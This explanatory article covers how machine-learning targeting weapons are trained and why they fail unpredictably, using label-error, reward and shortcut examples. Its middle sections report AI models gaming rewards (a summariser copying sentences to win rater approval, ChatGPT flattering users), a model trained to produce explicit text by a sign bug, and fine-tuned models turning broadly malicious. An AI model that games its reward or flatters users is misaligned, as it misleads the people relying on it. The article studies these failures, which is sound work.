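# Why machine-learning weapons can fail unpredictably, and why their targeting is hard to explain

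## What is a machine-learning weapon, and how does it differ from an ordinary programmed one?

A machine-learning weapon uses software that recognises targets by patterns a computer has drawn from example data, whereas engineers write the target criteria for an ordinary programmed weapon themselves. Learned software also runs in tools that only point out possible targets to military staff. Armed forces want it because many targets are hard to describe in written rules. An engineer can state a missile's speed in one line, but has no workable list of pixel conditions for recognising a tank under camouflage netting. However, a mistake that people make while building the system can become part of the learned pattern and appear only in use, and the reasons for a particular output can remain unclear even to people who have the complete software.

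Weapons that attack without a person picking the target are much older than machine learning. Warships have carried automatic guns against incoming missiles since the 1970s. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how the software of such air defences works in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019): sensors detect an incoming object, and the weapon fires if the object's speed and path fall within set limits. With invented numbers, the rule might read:

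*Fire if the object is closing faster than 300 metres per second and its projected path passes within 500 metres of the ship.*

Anyone who reads this line can work out what the gun will do with a given object. It will ignore a missile closing at 290 metres per second, and it will fire on a friendly jet closing at 310 on the wrong course, because the rule doesn't check whose aircraft it is. Both could be serious mistakes, but a reviewer can find them by reading the rule, and an engineer can correct them by changing a number or adding a condition.

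### One engagement, from sensor to strike

In June 2026 the manufacturer SkyFall presented the P1-SUN Long, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts other aircraft. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026), its AI learned from more than 10,000 videos of real combat interceptions. The drone can detect an aerial target on its own at up to 800 metres. After an operator confirms the target, the drone locks on, follows it and destroys it.

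Makers divide the work between hand-written and learned code in different ways, but a typical engagement of this kind starts with a frame from the camera. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 921,600 numbers, which hand-written code scales. A learned target recognition model then turns the list into a score for each class, for example 0.94 for "drone", 0.04 for "bird" and 0.02 for "background". Hand-written code compares the top score with a threshold. If "drone" stays above 0.90 for ten frames in a row, a box appears on the operator's screen. After the operator presses a key, a tracker, which may be learned or hand-written, keeps the box on the moving object. Hand-written steering equations fly the weapon towards the object, and a hand-written condition on distance or contact sets off the charge.

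The ICRC reported a similar division in civilian robots in 2019. Self-driving cars generally used machine learning to process images and traditional rules to make decisions and control the vehicle. Much of a machine-learning weapon may therefore be ordinary code. A reviewer can read the line that compares a score with 0.90, but no line in the program states what makes an object score above 0.90. A score of 0.94 means "right 94 times in a hundred" only if someone has compared such scores with actual results and found that they match.

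### Training, labels, reward and the test set

A target recognition model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are the weights, and a modern image model has millions of them or more. Training is the automatic procedure that sets them. In its commonest form, supervised learning, people first collect images and attach a label to each: "tank", "civilian truck", "empty field". The training program runs an image through the formula, compares the output with the label, computes a penalty for the difference (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. It repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, training looks for weights *w* that make the average loss small:

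L(w) = (1/N) × [ loss(f(x₁, w), y₁) + … + loss(f(x_N, w), y_N) ]

Here *N* is the number of examples, each *x* is an image, each *y* is its label and *f* is the model. Nothing in the expression defines a tank. The model learns about tanks only from the labelled images, and its weights can encode any feature that helps lower the average loss, whether or not it has to do with tanks. The ICRC therefore concludes that neither the developer nor the user knows what such a system has learned. People still choose the images and the list of classes, write the labels and program the loss.

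Some systems learn through reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of labels. Developers write a function that awards points, perhaps adding one point for an interception and deducting a small amount for every second of flight. The algorithm tries different actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its weights to collect more points. This method suits planning strategy and choosing actions, while image recognition mostly relies on examples.

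To find out whether training has worked, developers hold some examples back. Of 10,000 labelled images, they might train the model on 8,000 and keep 2,000 as a test set that is not used in training. Testing on the training images would show little, since a large model can reproduce the answers it was fitted to. If the model labels 1,900 of the 2,000 test images correctly, its test accuracy is 95 per cent. That figure describes performance on images like those in the collection. The ICRC points out that developers can assess a model only against the data they have, because no collection contains every input the model might receive in the field.

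### Who decides on the attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person who decides whether to attack. Either can run on written rules or on a learned model, so an autonomous weapon doesn't necessarily use machine learning. The ship's gun, for example, is autonomous but runs entirely on written rules. Machine learning is also used in decision support, for example in a program that marks vehicles on satellite images for an analyst. A survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by ICRC, found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting in 2017. Of these, 49 met ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and 50 used automatic target recognition to support a human decision. ICRC added that the existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple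 written rules.

The P1-SUN Long falls between decision support and an autonomous weapon. Its software finds a possible target and a person approves it, as with decision support, but the machine then carries out the attack. It is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because the operator decides on the specific target. It could be made autonomous with little change to its hardware, by removing the step in which the software waits for the operator to press a key. The ICRC warned in 2019 that remote-controlled weapons could become autonomous "with just a software upgrade".

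Writers define machine-learning weapons differently. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI-LAWS" (AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems) for any system that needs machine learning to function and contributes to decisions on lethal force with some degree of autonomy. The term includes systems that only advise and are overseen by a human, because advice can shape a lethal decision as surely as direct control of a weapon can. That reasoning is fair, but the term groups together systems in which errors have different effects. In an autonomous weapon, a wrong classification can lead straight to an attack. In a decision-support system, it first reaches a person, who may catch it, given enough time and independent information. People also tend to trust a machine's output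 too much, which researchers call automation bias, so human oversight is a weaker check than it appears.

### Frozen models and models that change

The model in a machine-learning weapon can be frozen or can keep learning in service. Developers fix a frozen model's weights before use. It gives a new output for each new image, as a pocket calculator gives a new result for each new sum, but its formula stays the same from one mission to the next. A model that keeps learning changes its weights in response to what its sensors pick up, so the formula itself changes. Much public writing describes learning weapons as if they learned while they fly. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), refers to their "ability to adapt in real time", which could describe either kind of model.

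The ICRC calls training that stops before deployment off-line learning, and training that continues during use online learning. It reported that most civilian applications stopped training before deployment, because combining training with use led to more errors and failures. Its example of online learning was a chatbot that users quickly led to express extremist views. A common practice falls between the two. Developers gather new footage, retrain the model at base and load the new weights into the weapon. The model stays fixed during each mission but changes with each update, so earlier test results are for a model the weapon no longer uses.

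A model with frozen weights can still perform worse when conditions change, such as when an enemy repaints its vehicles or the season changes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this kind of gradual decline drift and count it among the risks particular to AI weapons. After an incident, investigators can run the same image through the frozen model again. If the model learns online, they can do this only if someone saved the weights as they were at the time of the incident.

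### Predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two properties that AI should have and that people conflate in everyday speech. Predictability is the degree to which people can say beforehand what a system will do in given circumstances. Understandability is the degree to which they can say afterwards why it did what it did.

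A system can be hard to predict without being hard to explain, and vice versa. For example, a device might toss a coin electronically and release a flare on heads. Two lines of code explain it completely, and after any toss an engineer can state exactly why it did or didn't release a flare. Nobody can predict the next toss, although a thousand tosses will release about five hundred flares. By contrast, an image model might have correctly labelled 9,990 of 10,000 clear daylight photographs of one type of tank. An operator can predict its output for the next such photograph with good confidence, but there may be nobody who can say which features of the picture produced that output.

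Understanding how a weapon's model works matters most when the weapon meets something unlike what it has handled before. The campaign group Article 36 has argued more broadly, in a podcast, that without sufficient understanding of a weapon "we will lose predictability". In the tank example, though, past successes help predict how the model will handle similar photographs, even if nobody understands how it works. The 9,990 past successes are a poor guide to a photograph taken through smoke, or one of a tank with a shed built over it, and in those cases it would be very useful to know what the model responds to.

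Predictability also depends on what one is trying to predict. The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s, circles until it picks up a radar signal and then dives at the source. It uses a simple tracking function, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite it as an early autonomous weapon that behaves predictably. The ICRC describes anti-radar weapons of this type as predictable in a narrow sense, because they attack only a known kind of signal, but highly unpredictable in a broad sense, because the user does not know which radar the weapon will strike, when, or who will be nearby. A learned model adds a second uncertainty, because the user also may not know how the weapon will classify what it meets. The ICRC treats reliability separately, as a measure of how often a system fails. A landmine that always explodes under a given weight is very reliable, even though the people who laid it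 do not know who will step on it.

### What is in use in 2026

*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, confirms that the military uses AI for decision support. It describes the Department of Defense's Maven project, which dates from 2017 and automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. This helps commands locate the objects and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. GAO also examined other uses of AI, including automatic target recognition. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, but that total covers the whole department and is not a count of weapons. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, by the think tank cep, adds that the Maven Smart System helps frontline operators identify and strike targets and works through approval by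 the chain of command.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that both sides in the Ukraine war have used machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of an attack, when a drone locks on to a target that an operator has already chosen. Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă that people still decide whether to attack (*Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*, 2026).

Reports of fully autonomous attacks rest on thinner evidence. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that in a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially maintains that it fields no such systems. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the event as established. According to Meduza,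 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, made the more limited admission that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

The better documented case is Russian. On 6 July 2026 a drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) both relay an investigation by The New York Times, so they count as one account. Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the station and that its software was meant to choose the final target, apparently propane tanks. They noted that the drone had no antenna for receiving an operator's commands, that the group of about six drones kept radio silence, and that the drone's unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer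 held terrain images and code showing which kinds of object the system had learned to attack. Those contents suggest that the model was trained before launch, and nothing in them suggests that it learned in flight. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but the account of what the software did rests on the Ukrainian examination. The drone failed to get around a building beside the station and exploded there without reaching the tanks.

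## How does a programming error become a faulty pattern in a system that learns?

Training fits a model to its labels and rewards whether or not they are correct. If some are wrong, the finished software may still have no faulty line that an engineer could find and correct. An error in ordinary software can be just as deadly, but it is somewhere in the code, as in the well-documented failure of an American air defence battery in 1991.

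### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A battery of Patriot missiles protecting the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

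The computer predicted where a missile would appear next from the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection. It then processed radar returns only from that area, called the range gate. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the program converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so each conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tick since the computer was switched on. At 36,000 ticks an hour, the clock error grew by 0.0034 seconds an hour. For a target flying at about 2,000 metres per second, the speed that GAO's figures imply, an error of that size moves the range gate by 7 metres.

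| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Israeli users had measured a shift of 20 per cent of the range gate after 8 hours, or 2.5 per cent an hour. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

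The Patriot's designers had expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on the 16th. On the 21st it warned users about "very long run times", but did not say how many hours that meant, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to cause a failure. The new software reached Dhahran on the 26th, a day after the attack. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds, and doing so every few hours would have set the clock back to zero each time.

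Readable code let GAO determine the cause, though it did not save anyone. GAO staff examined the tracking programs down to the machine instructions that produced the error, and checked the Army's correction by doing the calculation themselves. Anyone who knew about the faulty conversion could predict the error at any hour with a single multiplication. The same corrected calculation fixed every battery that received it.

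### A labelling script and sensor B

Suppose a team is training a target recognition model to tell trucks carrying missile launchers from civilian trucks. In this invented example, the team has 10,000 images, half of each class. Most come from sensor A, but 1,000 of each class come from sensor B, which leaves faint stripes across its images. A script that merges the files misreads one column and labels all of sensor B's civilian trucks "launcher". One label in ten is now wrong, and every striped image is labeled "launcher".

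The simplest learned classifier, logistic regression, adds up weighted features of the image to get a score *z* and turns it into a probability *p* that the image shows a launcher:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w_T × x_T + w_B × x_B

Here *x_T* is 1 if the image shows a launch tube and 0 if not, *x_B* is 1 if it has stripes and 0 if not, and *b* is a constant. The label *y* is 1 for "launcher" and 0 for "civilian truck". With the usual loss, the gradient for each weight (how steeply the total loss changes as that weight changes) is:

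sum over all images of (p − y) × x

Training moves a weight in the direction opposite to its gradient. Sensor A's images add nothing to the gradient for the stripe weight *w_B*, because their *x_B* is 0. Each of the 2,000 images from sensor B has *y* = 1, and *p* is always below 1, so every *p* − *y* is negative. The gradient is therefore negative at every step, so the stripe weight can only increase.

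If all the weights start at zero, *p* is 0.5 for every image and the first sum is 2,000 × (−0.5) = −1,000. With correct labels, the 1,000 launchers would contribute −500 and the 1,000 civilian trucks +500, and the stripe weight would not move. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, which would make *w_B* settle at some positive value instead of rising for ever. Either way, training might arrive at *b* = −5, *w_T* = 10 and *w_B* = 10:

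| Image | Score z | Probability of "launcher" | Label in the data | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A, civilian truck | −5 | 0.007 | civilian truck | civilian truck |
| Sensor A, launcher | 5 | 0.993 | launcher | launcher |
| Sensor B, civilian truck | 5 | 0.993 | launcher | civilian truck |
| Sensor B, launcher | 15 | above 0.999 | launcher | launcher |

The model fits the labels almost perfectly. The team tests it on 2,000 more images with the same mix, labelled by the same script. These include 200 civilian trucks from sensor B that the script has wrongly labelled "launcher". The model also outputs "launcher" for these trucks, so the test program counts all 200 as correct. Measured accuracy is close to 100 per cent, but true accuracy is 90 per cent.

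Then the armed forces install the model on an aircraft that carries only sensor B. It flies over 1,000 trucks, 10 of which are launchers. Every image has stripes, so the model flags all 1,000 trucks as launchers, and only 1 per cent of the flags are right. This difference between the test data and the field data is called a distribution shift. Sensor B supplied a fifth of the test images but supplies all of the field images, and launchers have gone from half of the trucks in the test to one in a hundred in the field.

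The faulty script is not on the aircraft, so an engineer who reads the onboard code will find nothing wrong with it. Correcting the script does not change the model until someone trains it again. Before training, a simple count of labels by sensor would have revealed the mistake by showing 2,000 launchers and no civilian trucks from sensor B, but someone had to think of sorting the images by sensor rather than by date, place, altitude, weather or annotator. A deep network would have no single stripe weight to inspect, since the influence of the stripes would be spread over many weights. Training would still push in the same direction, because it starts from the same difference *p* − *y* at the output. Models can also learn patterns like the stripes from correctly labelled data.

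### Random and systematic label errors

Wrong labels are common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. Military images can be harder to label. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* that only experts can interpret radar images, and that the vehicles in them often give off no signal that would confirm what they are.

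A serious objection to this worry is that neural networks can learn well from very bad labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took images of handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. At the highest noise level, about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with about 10 by pure chance. The network still identified more than 90 per cent of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. On small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was above 85 per cent with ten random labels for each correct one.

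Random labelling errors do little harm because correct labels usually outnumber them among similar images. If the 1,000 wrong labels from the truck example are scattered at random over all 10,000 images, about 90 per cent of civilian trucks of any appearance, striped or not, still have the right label. Training moves *p* towards the average label, which for these trucks is about 0.1, so the model still classes them as civilian. True accuracy stays near 100 per cent, but accuracy measured on a test set with the same random errors is about 90 per cent, so the test makes the model look worse than it is. The sensor B mistake made the model look better than it was, because every one of sensor B's civilian trucks had the wrong label and there were no correct labels to offset the error.

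Rolnick and colleagues found the same limit. Their networks worked as long as the correct label remained the most likely one for each class. The wrong labels in their tests could depend on an image's class but never on the particular image. The networks also needed more correct labels as the proportion of wrong ones grew. Reaching 90 per cent accuracy on the digits required 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty.

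In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculated how many wrong labels a classifier can tolerate. With *c* classes and uniformly random errors, the tipping point is a share of (*c* − 1)/*c* wrong labels, or 90 per cent for ten classes and 50 per cent for two. If all the errors in a class go to one other class, the tipping point is 50 per cent however many classes there are. But when errors depended on the features of the example, accuracy on their artificial data could fall significantly with only 10 or 20 per cent of labels wrong. The most damaging errors were on clear examples, far from any real boundary between classes, because they create a boundary where none should be. The wrong labels on Sensor B's civilian trucks are errors of this type, because the trucks themselves were not ambiguous.

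Collecting more images with the same mistake does not help. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) considered the share ε of cases in which the corrupted labels favour a different class from the true ones. They showed that, with two classes, no method that learns only from those labels can guarantee an extra error below ε/2, however much data it has. Ordinary training, which ignores the problem, has an extra error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks as data are added. In the truck example ε is 10 per cent, so the best possible guarantee is 5 per cent, and ordinary training gives the full 10.

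Real annotation mistakes probably resemble the harmful kind more than the harmless kind. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) treats errors that depend on the image as more realistic than errors that depend only on the class, because annotators mislabel ambiguous images more often. The experiments that found little harm mostly used random or class-based errors, which are easier to generate.

The experiment closest to weapons is by Fu and colleagues, who trained models on 2,747 radar images of ten types of military vehicle after deliberately mislabelling some of them. An ordinary network scored 86.4 per cent with 20 per cent of labels randomly wrong, 77.9 per cent with 40 per cent wrong and 54.9 per cent with 60 per cent wrong. When the wrong labels named a similar vehicle, such as a T-62 tank for a T-72, it scored 94.5 per cent with 20 per cent wrong and 76.9 per cent with 40 per cent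 wrong. Random errors therefore did considerable harm with only two or three hundred images per vehicle type, and confusing similar vehicles was not consistently worse. The experiment did not include errors tied to one sensor or location, so it leaves the sensor B case untested on military data.

Wrong labels in the held-out data can also affect which model developers choose. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that uniformly random errors are the only kind for which the model that scores best on wrong labels is always the best on correct ones. In one of its experiments, 42 per cent of labels were swapped between pairs of classes, and the model that looked best was 18 per cent less accurate than the best available. At the much lower error rate of a few per cent found in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, correcting the labels left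 the ranking of models unchanged.

### Faulty data preparation

Data preparation can go wrong even when every label is right. Before training, scripts select, copy, crop and rescale the images, and the weapon's onboard code has to treat new images the same way. If the training code stores colours in the order red, green, blue and the onboard code reads them as blue, green, red, the model receives brown vehicles that look blue, even though each program may be correct by its own specification. Tests that reuse the training code will not reveal the mismatch, but a test with the actual camera and onboard computer may.

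Scripts can also leave data out. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that early versions of its language model Claude Opus 4 would follow dangerous instructions, such as requests to help plan terrorist attacks. The company said it had accidentally omitted a dataset during training, and that restoring the dataset largely fixed the problem (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic did not think the omission was the only cause and also made other changes to the training, so the case doesn't show how much the missing data alone mattered.

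In a target recognition model, the equivalent error would be a script that fails to copy a folder of ambulance images. Training then never penalises the model for giving an ambulance a high score as a military truck. If the same script builds the test set, the test set has no ambulances either.

### A mis-stated objective or reward

In reinforcement learning, the error can be in the reward. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a system meant to reduce the enemy's presence, measured by the sound of gunfire. It attacks building sites and firework displays. Suppose the reward function deducts one point for each loud bang. The system would lose five points when a hidden rifleman fires five shots and 200 points when a festival sets off 200 fireworks, so it would gain forty times as much by silencing the festival. Every line of the program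 could still do what its author intended. A designer would probably notice so crude a measure, but a reward with a dozen terms is harder to check by eye.

A plain coding slip can do it too. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to continue stories in a positive, happy tone. People rated its output, the ratings set a reward *r*, and a penalty kept the text close to ordinary language. If *D* is the distance from ordinary language and β sets the strength of the penalty, training was supposed to maximise

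r − β × D

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, which is easy to spot. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals together meant that training maximised

−r − β × D

The model therefore kept writing fluent English but was trained to get the worst possible rating. In the intended version, the ideal model's probability of producing a text is proportional to the text's ordinary probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. The bug changes that factor to e^(−r/β). Given a happy sentence with a reward of +1, an equally natural sentence with a reward of −1, and a β of 0.5, the correct program would favour the happy sentence by about 55 to 1, and the faulty one would reverse those odds. The instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text,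 so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the start of the story. The team was asleep and found out when training had finished.

If a programming error reversed an interceptor's entire reward, developers would probably notice in the first simulated test, because the weapon would avoid its targets. A reversed sign on one small term could go unnoticed for longer. If the reward adds points for flying over houses instead of deducting them, the interception rate may not change, and a team that measures only interceptions will see nothing unusual.

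Ziegler and colleagues also had a problem that did not come from a bug in the code. They trained another model to summarise texts and told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but said nothing about copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71 per cent of its sentences on one collection of texts and 98 per cent on the other. Raters preferred its summaries to those written by people 96 and 84 per cent of the time, respectively. The team suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because that was quick, so the reward measured something other than the quality the team had in mind.

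Sometimes the fault lies in how rewards combine. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's account of an update that made ChatGPT too eager to agree with its users. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Such faults are not always found quickly. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of a model's written reasoning to the reward function and went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models.

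### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when the test set contains the same or nearly the same material as the training set, so a good score no longer shows how the model handles new cases. The cause is often a careless split. Suppose the 10,000 images are frames from 400 video clips, 25 from each, and a script randomly assigns 8,000 frames to training and the other 2,000 to testing. A typical test frame then has about 19 near-copies from the same clip in the training set, so a model that has memorised the clips will pass. Splitting by clip fixes this, because all 25 frames from a clip then go to the same set.

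The standard test in the radar study by Fu and colleagues has a weakness of this kind. The training and test images show the same individual vehicles, seen from 17 degrees above the horizontal in training and 15 degrees in the test. The only T-72, for example, was serial number 132, so a high score may mean only that the model recognises that vehicle, not T-72s in general. Fu and colleagues disclose this and also ran a harder test, in which the individual T-72s and BMP-2 infantry vehicles had not appeared in training. With 30 per cent of labels randomly wrong, an ordinary network averaged 58.2 per cent on the harder test. It scored 77.9 per cent on the standard test, even with 40 per cent of labels wrong. The harder test also used different versions of the vehicles and four types instead of ten, so the gap does not measure the effect of leakage alone. But it is large enough to make the standard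 score a poor guide to how a model would do on an enemy's vehicles, none of which were available for training.

### Retraining on the system's own outputs

Once a system is in use, its outputs are an easy source of new training labels. If the model flags a truck as a launcher and a reviewer accepts the flag, the image joins the next training set as a confirmed launcher. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers catch 40 of the errors. The other 60 enter the training set with the 900 correct flags, so about 6 per cent of the new launcher labels are wrong.

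That depends on how the errors are distributed. If all 100 wrong flags show the same kind of vehicle, say a water tanker, only the labels on tankers matter. Suppose the team also returns the 40 rejected images, relabelled "civilian truck". Tankers now have 60 wrong labels and 40 right ones. If the model has no other data on tankers, it will settle at *p* = 0.6 for them and, with a threshold of 0.5, keep flagging them.

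Review stops the error if reviewers catch more than 50 of the 100 mislabelled tankers and their corrections go back into training, because correct labels on tankers then outnumber wrong ones. If the software simply deletes the rejected images, every tanker left in the new data is labelled "launcher", whether reviewers catch 40 and leave 60 or catch 90 and leave ten.

Fresh labels can also stop it. With 60 wrong and 40 right, 21 more correctly labelled tankers would put the correct labels in the majority. Labellers must not see the model's answer, or they may repeat it. The new images must also include tankers, because 5,000 images of other trucks would leave tankers at about 0.6. None of this helps with launchers the model failed to flag, because those never reach a reviewer.

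*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a loop in ChatGPT, which had begun to mention goblins and gremlins often. OpenAI had trained the model to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for that personality happened to favour answers with creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, such answers scored higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

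But mentions of goblins also rose by nearly the same proportion when nobody had selected the Nerdy setting. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. Some of the model's answers had also been used as examples in later supervised training, and staff found many creature words in the examples used for GPT-5.5. That model, whose training started before anyone found the cause, never had a Nerdy setting but still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data and meanwhile gave GPT-5.5 a written instruction to suppress the habit in OpenAI's coding tool. The habit was harmless and easy to notice, but staff traced its cause only months after first clearly seeing it in November 2025. Users would find it harder to notice a target recognition model slowly coming to favour one kind of roof or road.

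### Narrow training with broad effects

The goblins spread from one setting to the rest of the product. In 2025 Betley and colleagues produced a much more worrying spread in an experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished language model, on 6,000 answers to programming requests, all containing insecure code (fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples). The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

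The insecure code was deliberate, so the experiment does not show how often honest mistakes would have this effect, but later studies give some idea. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Even a mild effect required 75 per cent bad examples for code and 25 per cent for subtly wrong health advice. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce the malicious answers to 0.1 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the broad effect usually grew as the model fitted the narrow examples more closely. They also produced the effect by training on answers that people had written on a chemistry forum. It was strongest with the most downvoted answers, but even the most upvoted answers produced some of it.

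The main explanation applies specifically to language models. A model trained on huge amounts of text learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Bad advice is easier to reproduce in the voice of a bad adviser, so fine-tuning strengthens that voice, and the model then uses it to answer other questions too. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature for a "toxic persona" and could raise or lower the rate of malicious answers by adjusting it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) matched such features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Nadaf blocked the relevant directions inside a smaller model during fine-tuning, and malicious answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, although the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Nadaf also found that, in that model, the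 insecure code produced malicious answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time and the security-course version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. The reassuring framing therefore did not help, which fits poorly with the original finding.

This is weak evidence about target recognition. A model that only sorts vehicle images into classes hasn't learned about villains it could imitate, and there is no reason to expect that a few hundred mislabelled trucks would make it generally malicious. The percentages don't apply to such a model either. They would be more relevant to a decision-support system that uses a language model to summarise reports or suggest targets.

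An image classifier uses many of the same weights for all its classes, so retraining it to fix one confusion, say between tankers and launchers, can also change its output for buses. The studies of language models did not measure this effect in image models, but a team can measure it by running the old and new versions on the same images of every class, including the classes it did not mean to change.

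## Why can a targeting model pass its tests for the wrong reasons?

A model can learn the wrong pattern even when the code and the labels are right. Training lowers the average loss, and any feature that separates the classes in the training images helps lower it. If every tank in a collection stands on snow and nothing else does, snow is as good a clue as a gun barrel. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Test images usually come from the same collection, so the shortcut works on them too.

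### How training rewards a shortcut

Suppose a team photographs 1,000 missile launchers at a desert range and 1,000 civilian trucks on farmland, and labels every image correctly. Camouflage netting hides the launch tube in 200 of the launcher images. The team trains the same simple classifier as in the sensor B example, this time with one weight for a visible tube and one for sand:

z = b + w_T × x_T + w_S × x_S

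The gradient for each weight is again the sum of (*p* − *y*) × *x*. The truck images add nothing to either sum, because they show neither a tube nor sand. With all weights at zero, *p* is 0.5, so the sum is 800 × (−0.5) = −400 for the tube and 1,000 × (−0.5) = −500 for sand. Sand gets the larger push at every later step too, because all 1,000 launchers contribute to its sum. As the sand weight grows, *p* approaches 1 for the launchers, which leaves less error for the tube weight to correct. Training might stop at *b* = −5.5, *w_S* = 10 and *w_T* = 3:

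| Image | Number in training data | Score z | Probability of "launcher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher on sand, tube visible | 800 | 7.5 | above 0.999 |
| Launcher on sand, tube hidden | 200 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| Civilian truck on farmland | 1,000 | −5.5 | 0.004 |
| Civilian truck on sand | 0 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| Launcher on farmland, tube visible | 0 | −2.5 | 0.076 |

The model classifies every training image correctly, and it would do the same for held-out images from the same two places. In use, it would flag civilian trucks in the desert and miss launchers on farmland. A few hundred photographs of civilian trucks on sand would have helped, since each adds a positive term to the gradient for the sand weight, which lowers that weight during training. But the team would have had to suspect that the model relied on sand before they knew to add those photographs.

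Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the shapes moved. Testing only on images with the original layout can't show which rule a network has learned, because at least three rules work on them: judging by shape, judging by location, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

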